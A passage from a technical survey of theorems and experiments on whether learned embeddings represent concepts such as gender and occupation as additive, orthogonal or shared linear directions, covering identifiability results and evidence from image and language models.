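The representation is thus additive, and the directions of different concepts are orthogonal.

The theorem covers two definitions of a valid set. Under the first, a valid set is any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. Under the second, it is one combination plus the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, a valid set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first definition and 11 under the second. For two concepts, any three of the four combinations form a valid set under both definitions.

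The threshold of one half ensures that every valid set contains a counterfactual pair for each concept. With ten concepts coded as 0 or 1, the 512 combinations with an even number of 1s contain no such pair, because changing one concept always makes that number odd. Any set of 513 combinations contains at least one pair for every concept.

### Why the directions must be orthogonal

The four-word example shows the argument most clearly for gender. One valid set contains *ingeniero*, *ingeniera* and *enfermero*, so *ingeniera* is its only word for a woman. Another has *enfermera* instead of *enfermero*, which leaves *ingeniero* as the only word for a man.

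1. Scale each classifier so that the points nearest the boundary score exactly 1 or −1. A word that is the only one of its gender must be among these points. Every word is the only one of its gender in some valid set, and stability makes the classifiers from all these sets the same. All the words for women therefore score 1 for gender and all the words for men score −1. The same reasoning applies to occupation.
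2. The weights of a maximum-margin classifier point along the shortest line between the two classes. In the first set, this line runs from *ingeniera* to some point on the segment between *ingeniero* and *enfermero*. In the second set, it runs from some point between *ingeniera* and *enfermera* to *ingeniero*. The classifiers are the same, so the two lines have the same direction and length.
3. If the first line ended anywhere except at *ingeniero*, following it would raise the score for being a nurse. If the second line started anywhere except at *ingeniera*, following it would lower that score. The same step can't do both, so both lines simply connect *ingeniera* and *ingeniero*. The nurses' gender step is the same by the same argument, which makes the representation additive.
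4. Changing occupation leaves the gender score unchanged, so the occupation step is at right angles to the gender weights. Those weights are parallel to the gender step, so the two steps are orthogonal.

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof only for the smaller sets, but a similar argument works for the larger ones. For example, the 512 combinations in which a concept is absent, plus one in which it is present, form a valid set with a single point on one side.

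They also prove the converse. If a representation is additive with orthogonal directions, two combinations that differ in a concept are never closer together than the two members of a counterfactual pair for that concept. Any valid set contains such a pair, so gradient descent finds the same classifier from each set.

Orthogonality results from learning by gradient descent. A learner given the fact that the slanted parallelogram is additive could calculate the missing word's position and then fit a correct classifier. Uselis and colleagues make this point for additive representations in general.

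### How strong are the premises?

Additivity depends largely on stability, because transferability without it allows some interaction between the concepts. If *enfermera* moves from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.3) in the square, classifiers trained on any three of the words still get both concepts right for the fourth, but the weight vectors for gender can differ by 26 degrees. The representation is no longer additive, and the parallelism of gender is 0.97.

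Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization and suggest that a version allowing small differences might suit practice better. Another difficulty is that stability concerns probabilities, which depend on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction. Gradient descent determines only the direction, and the proof fixes the length by the scaling in step 1.

The theorem is also strict in requiring that every valid set work, even the least favorable one. A practitioner with one random sample of 513 combinations only needs a classifier that works for that sample.

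The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed encoder, which already assigns a vector to every combination, including those missing from the classifier's training set. Eleven combinations may be enough to train ten classifiers on a representation with the right geometry, but the theorem doesn't establish how many an encoder needs to learn that geometry. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that real encoders are trained once, on a single dataset. In their experiments with synthetic data, networks trained from scratch developed additive and orthogonal representations, especially when there were many concepts.

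### Evidence from image models

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of existing image models: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. The main test images varied systematically in properties such as shape, size, colour and position.

To test additivity, they averaged the embeddings of all images that shared a value, such as "red", and approximated each embedding as a sum of these averages. They first kept only the directions used by linear probes for the concepts, then whitened the embeddings so that a few high-variance directions couldn't dominate the score. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, so the embeddings are only partly additive. Even a score of 60% is limited evidence of additivity, because in one of the paper's two-dimensional illustrations, a representation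 with no information about the second concept still scored 56% after whitening.

The directions of different concepts had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized model. Random directions in spaces of this size would average about 0.02 to 0.04, so the concepts were close to orthogonal but overlapped more than chance would predict. Within a concept, the average between different values, such as red and blue, was 0.53 to 0.55. This figure does not measure how parallel a single step is across contexts.

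Probes trained on 10% of the combinations were also more accurate on unseen combinations when the model had a higher additivity score. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't establish that additivity caused the better accuracy. The experiments also don't test how correlation in the original training data affected the geometry.

### One concept in unrelated settings

The experiments of Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that having every combination in the data may not be enough. Large image collections probably contain twos and threes in every medium, yet the direction from two to three often failed to carry over between dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. This was fairly typical of the study's ten concepts, whose directions were detectable within a setting in 99.1% of tests but carried over to another setting in only 52.2%.

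How often directions carried over depended heavily on the concept. They did so in 99.3% of tests for the change from dog to horse across styles such as photographs and sketches, but in 18.3% for the change from dry to wet across different kinds of objects and scenes. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a shared direction emerges more easily when the visual cues stay the same, as a horse's shape does in a photograph and a sketch.

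Directions for the same concept in different media can be detectably similar but far from parallel. In one CLIP model, the direction from two to three carried over between all four media, but individual steps in one medium had an average cosine of only 0.08 to 0.29 with the direction from another, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a medium. In a model trained to classify images, only four of the twelve comparisons between media showed a detectable similarity, with cosines of at most 0.05.

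These measurements depend on approximate counterfactual pairs. Sonthalia and colleagues couldn't find two images that differed only in number, so they matched images whose embeddings were close. The paired images may also differ in style or other details, which would lower the cosines both within and between media.

When a model's directions were clearer within each setting, they also tended to align better between settings. CLIP-like models did well on both measures, possibly because captions use the same word for three fingers and a handwritten 3, whereas nothing in the pixels connects them. Sonthalia and colleagues point out this difference between text and images but don't test whether captions cause the directions to align.

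## What next-token prediction fixes about a representation

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes unlabelled data and an arbitrary decoder, and neither assumption holds for a language model. Each context is labelled with its next token, and predictions are always computed by applying a softmax to the inner products of the embedding with the unembeddings. After a nonlinear change to the embeddings, such as cubing every coordinate, generally no choice of unembeddings could restore the original predictions.

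The data therefore constrain the embeddings much more tightly than they constrain the latent coordinates of a VAE. But the basic theorem compares two trained models with each other, not a model with the true factors, and it doesn't involve concepts.

### Two models with the same predictions

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) considers two models that produce the same next-token distribution in every context. The first has $d$-dimensional embeddings $f$ and unembeddings $g$, and the second has $d$-dimensional embeddings $f'$ and unembeddings $g'$.

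1. The models agree on the log-ratio of any two tokens' probabilities, so by the log-ratio formula for the softmax model,
$$f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y_1)-g'(y_0)\big) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big).$$
2. Repeat this for $d$ pairs of tokens, and let the differences between unembeddings be the columns of two $d \times d$ matrices, $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$ for every context.
3. If both matrices are invertible,
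$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x) = A f(x).$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. A similar argument shows that differences between unembeddings are transformed by $A^{-\top}$.

An earlier example used such a change of coordinates to turn a slanted parallelogram into a square without affecting the predictions. The theorem is the converse, that only changes of this kind preserve the predictions. So if two models make the same predictions and the gender steps for nurses and engineers are exactly parallel in one, they are exactly parallel in the other, but the angle between gender and occupation can differ.

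The premise in step 3 is the diversity condition. It requires at least $d+1$ tokens, and the vocabulary of a model like LLaMA-2 is far larger than $d$. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because random initialization and training almost never produce exactly dependent vectors. But the vectors can still be nearly dependent, in which case inverting the matrix would magnify small differences between the models.

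### When the contexts are not diverse enough

In *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025), the diversity condition requires the differences between unembeddings to span the whole space, and the embeddings to span it too. The embeddings can fail to do so even when the concepts are independent within every context.

In the earlier corpus with two contexts, the probabilities of a woman and of a nurse are both 0.947 on a hospital page and both 0.053 on the other page. If the unembeddings of the four Spanish words are the corners of the square, embeddings of (2.88, 2.88) and (−2.88, −2.88) give exactly these predictions. Moving *ingeniera* from (1, 0) to (2, −1) is perpendicular to the line containing both embeddings, so it changes neither inner product and the predictions stay the same. But the gender step is now (2, −1) for engineers and still (1, 0) for nurses, so the two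 pairs no longer share a gender direction.

A page about a women's engineering college would supply the missing context, as in the example for Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem. Its embedding, (2.88, −2.88), would remove this freedom.

Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and the premise that both models have the same number of coordinates. They split each vector into a part that affects the predictions and a part that doesn't, and call the dimension of the effective part the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if their effective parts match under suitable invertible linear maps. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

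In the two-page corpus, the effective complexity is 1. The effective part of an unembedding is its projection onto the line through the origin and (1, 1). The gender step and the occupation step both project to (0.5, 0.5), so the data fix only one direction, which the two concepts share.

### What "all or none" excludes

Whether two steps are parallel in their effective parts depends only on the predictions. For gender, they are parallel exactly when some non-zero constant $k$ satisfies

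$$\log\frac{p(\textit{enfermera}\mid x)}{p(\textit{enfermero}\mid x)} = k\,\log\frac{p(\textit{ingeniera}\mid x)}{p(\textit{ingeniero}\mid x)}$$

for every context $x$. Either all models with a given distribution have this property, or none do.

Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for relational linearity. Suppose a model's input is a sentence followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" The relation is linear if the part of the resulting embedding that matters for the answer equals a linear function of the sentence's own embedding plus a constant. A linear probe on the sentence's embedding can then reproduce the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". If one model has this property and the vectors involved lie within the effective parts, every model with the same next-token distribution has it too.

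The theorem rules out some explanations of entanglement. If two models make identical predictions, their effective gender steps are parallel in both or in neither, whatever their random seeds, optimisers or architectures. Correlation in the corpus can therefore affect whether the steps are parallel only by changing $p(y \mid x)$. The theorem doesn't establish whether the steps for a given concept are parallel in all models with the same predictions or in none, or explain why linear properties are so common.

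It also guarantees less than researchers observe. They often find parallel steps by plotting whole vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Large differences in the ineffective parts would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the models in use satisfy the diversity condition, or their training or architecture favours some of the equivalent solutions over others.

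Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested relational linearity in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For tense, they asked each model whether sentences were in the past, present or future, and trained a linear probe to predict its answer probabilities from the embedding of the sentence alone. The probe's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal, was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. Truthfulness was also largely linear, while the results for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model. The difference between Llama and Gemma doesn't contradict "all or none", because the two models have different distributions. The experiment examined one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether correlated properties have separate directions.

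### Models that agree only approximately

No two real models have exactly the same distribution. Marconato and colleagues note that a fixed number of coordinates may be too few to represent the distribution of real text, and that a softmax gives nonzero probability to sequences that never occur.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee similar representations. Even models whose likelihood is arbitrarily close to the maximum can have dissimilar representations.

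This is especially a problem for correlated concepts, because correlation makes some words rare. Suppose *ingeniera* has a probability of 0.001 in some context, but a model gives it 0.0001 and scales up the other words to compensate. The KL divergence is only 0.0014 nats, yet the log-ratio of *ingeniera* to *ingeniero* is off by 2.3. This error can noticeably change the gender step for engineers, but correcting it would barely reduce the training loss.

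Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between distributions, and models whose distributions are close by this measure do have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also studies approximate identifiability, using a distance between the models' logits, the scores that enter the softmax.

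Experiments by Roeder and colleagues suggest that real representations become more alike as models improve. They measured similarity as the average correlation between two sets of embeddings after applying the linear maps that best align them. Their simplest test used points in the plane, 18 classes and networks with a two-dimensional embedding, so all the premises held. Two networks reached almost the maximum similarity after about 4,000 training steps. In networks that matched the top half of an image to the bottom half, similarity increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

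They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final embeddings were much more similar across models than those from three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest. The comparison goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because the four models differ in both width and predictions.

Earlier layers may still be partly constrained. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that inner layers are nearly identifiable up to rigid transformations, which preserve angles. How close they come to this depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances.

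### From predictions to concepts

To connect embeddings with concepts, a theory has to model how concepts produce text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a configuration $c$ of discrete concepts, such as (female, nurse), generates both the context and the next token:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c).$$

The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Once the configuration is known, the context carries no further information about the next token. Each configuration $c$ has a posterior probability $p(c \mid x)$ given the context $x$, which is the text so far.

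By Bayes' rule, every configuration satisfies

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(c\mid x) + \log p(y\mid c) - \log p(c\mid x,y).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $c$, so it stays the same when the right side becomes an average over configurations, weighted by $p(c \mid y)$. Subtracting the equation for a reference token $y_0$ turns the left side into $f(x)\cdot(g(y)-g(y_0))$. With $d$ tokens that satisfy the diversity condition, Liu and colleagues can solve for the embedding:

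$$f(x) = A\,\ell(x) + b - (L^\top)^{-1}h(x).$$

Here $\ell(x)$ lists $\log p(c \mid x)$ for every configuration, $b$ is a constant and $L$ contains the differences between unembeddings. The matrix $A$ is $(L^\top)^{-1}D$, where row $j$ of $D$ lists the differences $p(c \mid y_j) - p(c \mid y_0)$. The error term comes from

$$h_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(c\mid y_j)}[\log p(c\mid x,y_j)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c\mid y_0)}[\log p(c\mid x,y_0)].$$

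In the Spanish example, each word determines both concepts, so the logarithms in $h$ are all $\log 1 = 0$. The embedding is then exactly a linear map of the log posterior, plus a constant. The error may not be zero when the vocabulary includes words like the English "nurse", which fits both genders.

For the general case, Liu and colleagues show that the error goes to zero under three conditions:

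- The context and the next token together almost determine the configuration, which means that its most likely value has a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ close to 0.
- The total variation distance (TV) between $p(c \mid y_j)$ and $p(c \mid y_0)$, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, shrinks faster than $1/|\log\varepsilon|$.
- For every configuration, $\log p(c \mid x,y_j)$ and $\log p(c \mid x,y_0)$ differ by at most $\delta$, which also goes to 0.

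The error $|h_j|$ is then at most about $2\,\mathrm{TV}\,|\log\varepsilon| + \delta$.

These conditions shrink the concept term along with the error. The absolute values in each row of $D$ add up to twice the TV, so $D\,\ell(x)$ also goes to zero, unless the log posteriors are much larger in magnitude than $\log\varepsilon$. The limit therefore doesn't show that the error is small compared with the concept term. The result is exact for the Spanish words, even though their TV is 1, which completely violates the second condition.

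Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is hard to verify. To check it, they trained probes for 27 concepts and rescaled each input's 27 probabilities to sum to 1, as a stand-in for the posterior. The TVs from a reference concept were between 0.08 and 0.29, and their products with $|\log\varepsilon|$ were below 0.09. But they estimated $\varepsilon$ at 0.747, which is far from 0, and the products were small because the logarithm of a number near 1 is small. With the same TVs and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the largest product would be about 2.0.

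Their simulations tested the simpler prediction that a linear classifier can read the concepts from the embeddings. They generated binary concepts from random causal graphs, turned them into binary observations, and trained a network to predict a hidden observation from the others. With three concepts, accuracy rose as the network received more observations, which leave less doubt about the concepts. The linear classifiers also worked for four to eight concepts and for denser graphs. The dependence between concepts was weaker than in the Spanish example, since all conditional probabilities were between 0.2 and 0.8. For a concept with a single cause, this limits the log-odds ratio to 2.8, compared with 4.4 for the four words.

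### More directions than concepts

The theorem relates the embedding to the joint posterior, which has $2^m$ entries for $m$ binary concepts. With gender and occupation coded as $s = \pm1$ and $t = \pm1$, as before, any log posterior over the four configurations has the form

$$\log p(s,t\mid x) = \mu(x) + s\,\alpha(x) + t\,\beta(x) + st\,\kappa(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a quarter of the log-odds ratio. The rows of $D$ sum to zero, so $\mu$ drops out, and the embedding becomes

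$$f(x) = \alpha(x)\,u + \beta(x)\,v + \kappa(x)\,w + \text{constant}.$$

Two concepts have three directions. Ten can need up to 1,023, most of them for interactions, and a model with fewer coordinates than directions has to compress them. The extra direction $w$ becomes irrelevant if the log-odds ratio is zero in every context, which the theorem doesn't assume. In that case, the joint posterior splits into one part per concept.

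Liu and colleagues nevertheless derive one direction per concept in a corollary for contexts that almost determine every concept. They show that the KL divergence between the joint posterior and the product of its marginals, such as $p(\text{gender} \mid x)\,p(\text{occupation} \mid x)$, goes to zero. They then replace the log of the joint posterior with the sum of the logs of the marginals.

This last step isn't valid in general. KL divergence weights each configuration by its probability, so it barely registers errors in the logs of unlikely configurations, but the embedding depends on those logs. Suppose a context gives (female, nurse) a probability of $1-\varepsilon_x$ and each of the other three configurations $\varepsilon_x/3$:

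| $\varepsilon_x$ | KL divergence from the product | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 5.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 10.3 |

As the context becomes more certain, the product becomes a better approximation as measured by KL divergence, but the log-odds ratio moves further from zero. In this example $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are all equal, so the interaction is as strong as either concept.

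Suppose there are four such contexts, one for each configuration. Changing gender moves the embedding along $u+w$ when the context indicates a nurse and along $u-w$ when it indicates an engineer. With the four Spanish words and three coordinates, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are linearly independent, so no change of coordinates makes these two steps parallel. If $u$ and $w$ are orthogonal and equally long, the parallelism between the steps is 0.

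If the remaining uncertainties about gender and occupation are instead independent of each other, $\kappa$ is zero and both steps lie along $u$. Either case can occur when the concepts are nearly certain.

Another corollary concerns linear probes, and part of it survives. In the example with four contexts, the sign of $\alpha(x)$ gives the gender, and a linear probe can read it because the three directions are independent. Gender is then linearly decodable without having a shared direction. But the probe's output need not follow the model's log-odds for gender. Those are

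$$\log\frac{p(\text{female, nurse}\mid x)+p(\text{female, engineer}\mid x)}{p(\text{male, nurse}\mid x)+p(\text{male, engineer}\mid x)},$$

and the log of a sum isn't a linear function of the separate logs.

Liu and colleagues tested the corollary on probes in Pythia, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, using the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences within its word pairs and trained a logistic classifier. They then normalized the directions and the classifiers' weights, and took the inner product of every direction with every classifier's weights. The resulting table was close to the identity matrix, meaning that each classifier aligned with its own concept's direction and much less with the others.

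The pattern persisted in Pythia and LLaMA-2 when the directions came from half of the word pairs and the classifiers from the other half, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels served as a chance baseline. It also appeared for eight noisier contrasts, such as positive and negative words. This is good evidence that the classifiers and the directions capture the same concepts. It is weaker evidence for separation, since unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The test also used one average direction per concept, so it couldn't detect a gender step that differs between nurses and engineers.

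Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, go directly from the embedding to a linear mixture of log posteriors, one for each concept. They assume that the entropy of the concepts given the context goes to zero, meaning that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. The example in the table satisfies this assumption, yet its interaction grows. They also assume that different tokens have similar concept posteriors, which again shrinks the concept terms along with the interactions. Even if the mixture is correct, many sets of concepts could produce the same embeddings, so they further assume that only a few concepts are active in each context.

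## Dependence that remains once the context is known

Whether the gender step is the same for nurses as for engineers depends on the log-odds ratio of gender and occupation in each context, which a softmax model has to learn anyway. It does not depend on the correlation over the whole corpus.

### A criterion for a shared direction

The criterion is a short derivation from the log-ratio formula. Assume that a model fits the next-token distribution exactly and that all four Spanish words have non-zero probability in every context. The log-odds of a woman over a man are then $f(x)\cdot(g(\textit{enfermera})-g(\textit{enfermero}))$ among nurses and $f(x)\cdot(g(\textit{ingeniera})-g(\textit{ingeniero}))$ among engineers. Subtracting the second from the first gives

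$$f(x)\cdot\Big[\big(g(\textit{enfermera})-g(\textit{enfermero})\big)-\big(g(\textit{ingeniera})-g(\textit{ingeniero})\big)\Big]=\log\frac{p(\textit{enfermera}\mid x)\,p(\textit{ingeniero}\mid x)}{p(\textit{enfermero}\mid x)\,p(\textit{ingeniera}\mid x)}.$$

The right side is $\theta(x)$, the log-odds ratio of gender and occupation given $x$. The bracket is four times the interaction term $c$, so $\theta(x) = 4f(x)\cdot c$. This equation doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, and it stays the same if gender and occupation swap roles.

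If the embeddings span the space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. The two gender steps are therefore equal exactly when $\theta(x)=0$ in every context. If the embeddings don't span the space, the same holds for the part of each vector that affects the predictions.

Coinciding steps make the representation additive, but gender and occupation could still share one line. They have different directions if the steps coincide and the log-odds of gender are not proportional to the log-odds of occupation across contexts.

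*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) proves a condition for conditional independence that covers any number of concepts, each with any number of values. The paper splits the unembeddings into components, one for each set of concepts. Each component depends jointly on the concepts in its set and averages to zero over the values of each one. Two groups of concepts are independent given a context and the remaining concepts exactly when the context's embedding is orthogonal to every component that involves both groups.

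If this independence holds in enough contexts for their embeddings to span the space, those components are zero, so it holds in every other context too. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 4,096 contexts with linearly independent embeddings are enough. If gender and occupation are independent in all of them, the model can't represent a dependence between the two in any other context.

### Constant ratios and unequal steps

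Suppose that $\theta(x)$ is the same non-zero number in every context. For example, the odds that a nurse is a woman might always be 81 times the odds that an engineer is, however common women are in the text. Then $\theta = 4.4$ and $f(x)\cdot c = 1.1$ everywhere. A model can achieve this with an embedding whose third coordinate is always 1 and the unembeddings

$$g(s,t) = (s,\ t,\ 1.1\,st),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are $+1$ for female and nurse and $-1$ for male and engineer.

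The third coordinate adds a fixed 1.1 for the two stereotypical words and subtracts the same amount for the other two. The gender steps are therefore (2, 0, 2.2) for nurses and (2, 0, −2.2) for engineers, which are not parallel.

Gender has no unembedding direction here under Park and colleagues' definition. But changing the context changes only the first two coordinates of the embedding, and the gender steps are identical in those coordinates. With a constant ratio, the steps are therefore equal along every difference between embeddings. A constant ratio is a much milder form of dependence than a varying one.

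The steps can also be parallel but unequal in length, which the definition allows. If the nurses' gender step is $\lambda$ times the engineers', the criterion becomes

$$\theta(x) = (\lambda-1)\,\log\frac{p(\textit{ingeniera}\mid x)}{p(\textit{ingeniero}\mid x)}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, if female engineers are three times as likely as male ones in a context, female nurses must be nine times as likely as male ones. If engineers are evenly split between men and women, nurses must be too, and if most engineers are men, the association between being a woman and being a nurse must reverse. Ordinary stereotypes don't follow this pattern, since most nurses may be women even where engineers are evenly split. If the gender steps are unequal, occupation also has no shared direction unless all four words lie on one line.

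Parallel steps of any positive length ratio have a simple interpretation if embeddings can point in every direction. Women are then more likely than men among nurses in exactly the contexts where they are more likely among engineers. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, use a condition of this kind for models that match images with captions. They prove that the caption vectors are additive if, for every possible image vector, the ranking of one concept's values never depends on the other concepts. (Four vectors on a line can be an exception.)

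Trager and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because people can usually identify an object and its background separately. It is less reasonable for text that does not specify gender. In a context with the proportions in the four-word table, a nurse is nine times as likely to be a woman as a man, and an engineer is nine times as likely to be a man as a woman.

Additivity can still be a useful approximation when the condition fails. Trager and colleagues replaced CLIP's vectors for 28,175 captions, each naming an attribute and an object, with sums built from only 360 vectors. The model then chose the right pair for 11.5% of images, up from 7.7%. On a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The interaction terms therefore contributed little to choosing the best caption, although none of these accuracies is high.

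### Two corpora

In the earlier example of hospital and building-site pages, gender and occupation have a pooled correlation of 0.81 but are independent within each context, so the log-odds ratio is zero in both. Pages about a women's engineering college supply the second direction that these two contexts lack. Even if the college pages make up only 1% of the corpus, an exactly fitted model must have separate directions for gender and occupation, although the pooled correlation is still 0.79.

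When the words are at the corners of a unit square, the three embeddings are (2.94, 2.94), (−2.94, −2.94) and (2.94, −2.94). They span the plane, and the criterion forces the interaction term to be zero.

Now add some old novels to the corpus, and suppose that each of their pages gives the four words the proportions in the table. The log-odds ratio is 4.4 in the novels and zero everywhere else. The interaction term must have an inner product of 1.1 with the novels' embedding and zero with the other three. Those three already span the plane, so the model needs a third coordinate. One solution is

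$$g(s,t) = \tfrac12(s,\ t,\ st), \qquad f(\text{novel}) = (0,\ 0,\ 2.2),$$

with the third coordinate of the other embeddings set to zero.

The third coordinate measures how strongly a context associates women with nursing. The gender step is now (1, 0, 1) for nurses and (1, 0, −1) for engineers, and no invertible change of coordinates makes these vectors parallel. Adding the novels barely changed the marginal correlation, but nurses and engineers no longer share a gender direction.

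The criterion applies however rare the novels are, because it assumes an exact fit. When they are rare, though, training pushes a model much less strongly to learn the third coordinate. Treating gender and occupation as independent in the novels raises the loss by 0.37 nats for each occurrence of one of the four words in a novel. If 1% of all occurrences of these words are in novels, the average increase is 0.0037 nats per occurrence.

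### Dependence between concepts in the context

The examples so far concern two concepts of the next word. A similar subtraction works for two concepts of the context, such as the gender and occupation of a person whom the text has already described. Write $f_{11}$, $f_{01}$, $f_{10}$ and $f_{00}$ for the embeddings of four contexts that differ only in these concepts. For any two tokens $y$ and $y'$, the quantity

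$$(f_{11}-f_{01}-f_{10}+f_{00})\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)$$

is zero if the two concepts have additive effects on the log-odds of $y$ over $y'$. If this holds for enough pairs of tokens to span the space, the embeddings are additive.

Trager and colleagues tested this prediction on a small transformer that learned to predict one symbol from two others, each with ten possible values. In the first version, the two inputs were independent given the output, so their effects on the log-odds were additive. The embeddings were already roughly additive before training, because each input was a separate token, and they remained so.

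In the second version, the researchers shuffled the input pairs so that the underlying concepts no longer corresponded to separate tokens. The additive structure was absent at first and emerged during training. In the third, they used a distribution without the independence property, and the embeddings started out roughly additive but lost that structure during training. Since the architecture favoured additivity at the start, this result is good evidence that dependence in the data can produce an interaction term. But a single synthetic experiment doesn't show how large such terms are in a language model.

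Trager and colleagues also suggest using the length of the interaction component as a rough geometric measure of dependence. In a sentence-embedding model, it was large for attribute–object pairs with a strong meaning of their own. But unlike the inner product $f(x)\cdot c$, this length depends on the choice of coordinates.

### The latent conditional model

Jiang and colleagues make a stronger assumption about how a context affects concepts. In their latent conditional model, a context either fixes each binary concept at one of its two values or leaves it open, so $m$ concepts give $3^m$ kinds of context. The fixed concepts alone determine the distribution of the open ones. For example, a hospital page can make women more likely only by fixing another concept associated with women.

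The concepts form a Markov random field, a probability distribution with a graph of direct dependencies. Each concept is independent of all the others given the values of its neighbours in the graph.

A context $d$ specifies the value of each concept, with ⋄ for a concept left open. Gender and occupation, with two values each, then have nine kinds of context. In (⋄, nurse), the next word is *enfermera* or *enfermero*, and the two words for engineers have probability zero. Only (⋄, ⋄) gives all four words a positive probability, so it is the only context in which the log-odds ratio exists. A softmax can't produce exact zeros, so in the other eight contexts the model can only approach the true distribution, and the data don't determine the relative sizes of probabilities that should be zero.

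### The theorem for independent concepts

Jiang and colleagues first consider a single concept $i$. For a combination of concept values $c$, let $c_{i\to1}$ and $c_{i\to0}$ be the same combination with concept $i$ set to 1 or 0. (This $c$ is a list of values, not the interaction term.) Their Theorem 3 assumes that

$$\log\frac{\hat p(c_{i\to0}\mid d)}{\hat p(c_{i\to1}\mid d)}=\log\frac{p(C_i=0)}{p(C_i=1)}$$

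for every combination $c$ and every context $d$ that leaves concept $i$ open, where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate. It concludes that all the steps for concept $i$ are parallel after projection onto the space spanned by the embeddings of those contexts.

The proof uses the log-ratio formula. By assumption, every step for the concept has the same inner product with each of those embeddings, so all the steps have the same projection.

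Jiang and colleagues state that the premise holds when the concepts are independent, but this is true only for combinations compatible with the context. In the context (⋄, nurse), the premise also fixes the ratio of *ingeniero* to *ingeniera*, although both words have a true probability of zero, so their true ratio is undefined (0/0). Fitting the possible words exactly wouldn't guarantee the ratio that the premise requires.

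The projection limits the conclusion further because it keeps only contexts that do not fix gender. When the concepts are independent, none of those contexts changes the odds of male versus female. If men and women are equally common, the log-odds are zero and the projected steps are zero vectors, which have no direction. Only the contexts that fix gender distinguish men from women, and the projection can remove the part of the step that they determine. Jiang and colleagues call this part ambiguous and use gradient descent to explain it.

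### The bound for dependent concepts

Theorem 10 extends the result to dependent concepts. Let $\mathrm{ne}(i)$ be the neighbours of concept $i$ in the graph. The theorem considers contexts that leave concept $i$ open but fix all its neighbours, and assumes that

$$\log\frac{\hat p(c_{i\to0}\mid d)}{\hat p(c_{i\to1}\mid d)}=\log\frac{p(C_i=0\mid C_{\mathrm{ne}(i)}=d_{\mathrm{ne}(i)})}{p(C_i=1\mid C_{\mathrm{ne}(i)}=d_{\mathrm{ne}(i)})}$$

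for every combination $c$. After projection onto the span of those contexts' embeddings, the steps for concept $i$ lie in a subspace of dimension at most $2^{|\mathrm{ne}(i)|}$. The bound is 1 for an isolated concept, 2 for a concept with one neighbour and 1,024 for a concept with ten.

The right side of the premise depends only on the context, so it is the same for every combination $c$. All the steps therefore have the same inner product with each embedding, and their projections are identical, so they lie on a single line however many neighbours the concept has. The bound in the proof comes from writing this common vector as a sum of up to $2^{|\mathrm{ne}(i)|}$ vectors and counting them, which makes it appear that each additional dependency lets a concept's direction vary more.

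The four words show how strong the premise is. Occupation is the only neighbour of gender, so the relevant contexts are (⋄, nurse) and (⋄, engineer). In the first, the premise requires *enfermera* to be nine times as likely as *enfermero*, which matches the table. It also requires *ingeniera* to be nine times as likely as *ingeniero*, even though neither word can follow that context. In the second context, it requires the reverse of both ratios. Both gender steps then have an inner product of 2.2 with the first context's embedding and −2.2 with the second's, so their projections coincide.

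Without the impossible cases, the nurse and engineer contexts would each constrain only the gender step for their own occupation, and nothing in the data would make the two projections parallel. As stated, the theorem obtains parallel steps by assuming the required behaviour on words that never occur, and the bound of $2^{|\mathrm{ne}(i)|}$ gives no further reason for the steps to be parallel.

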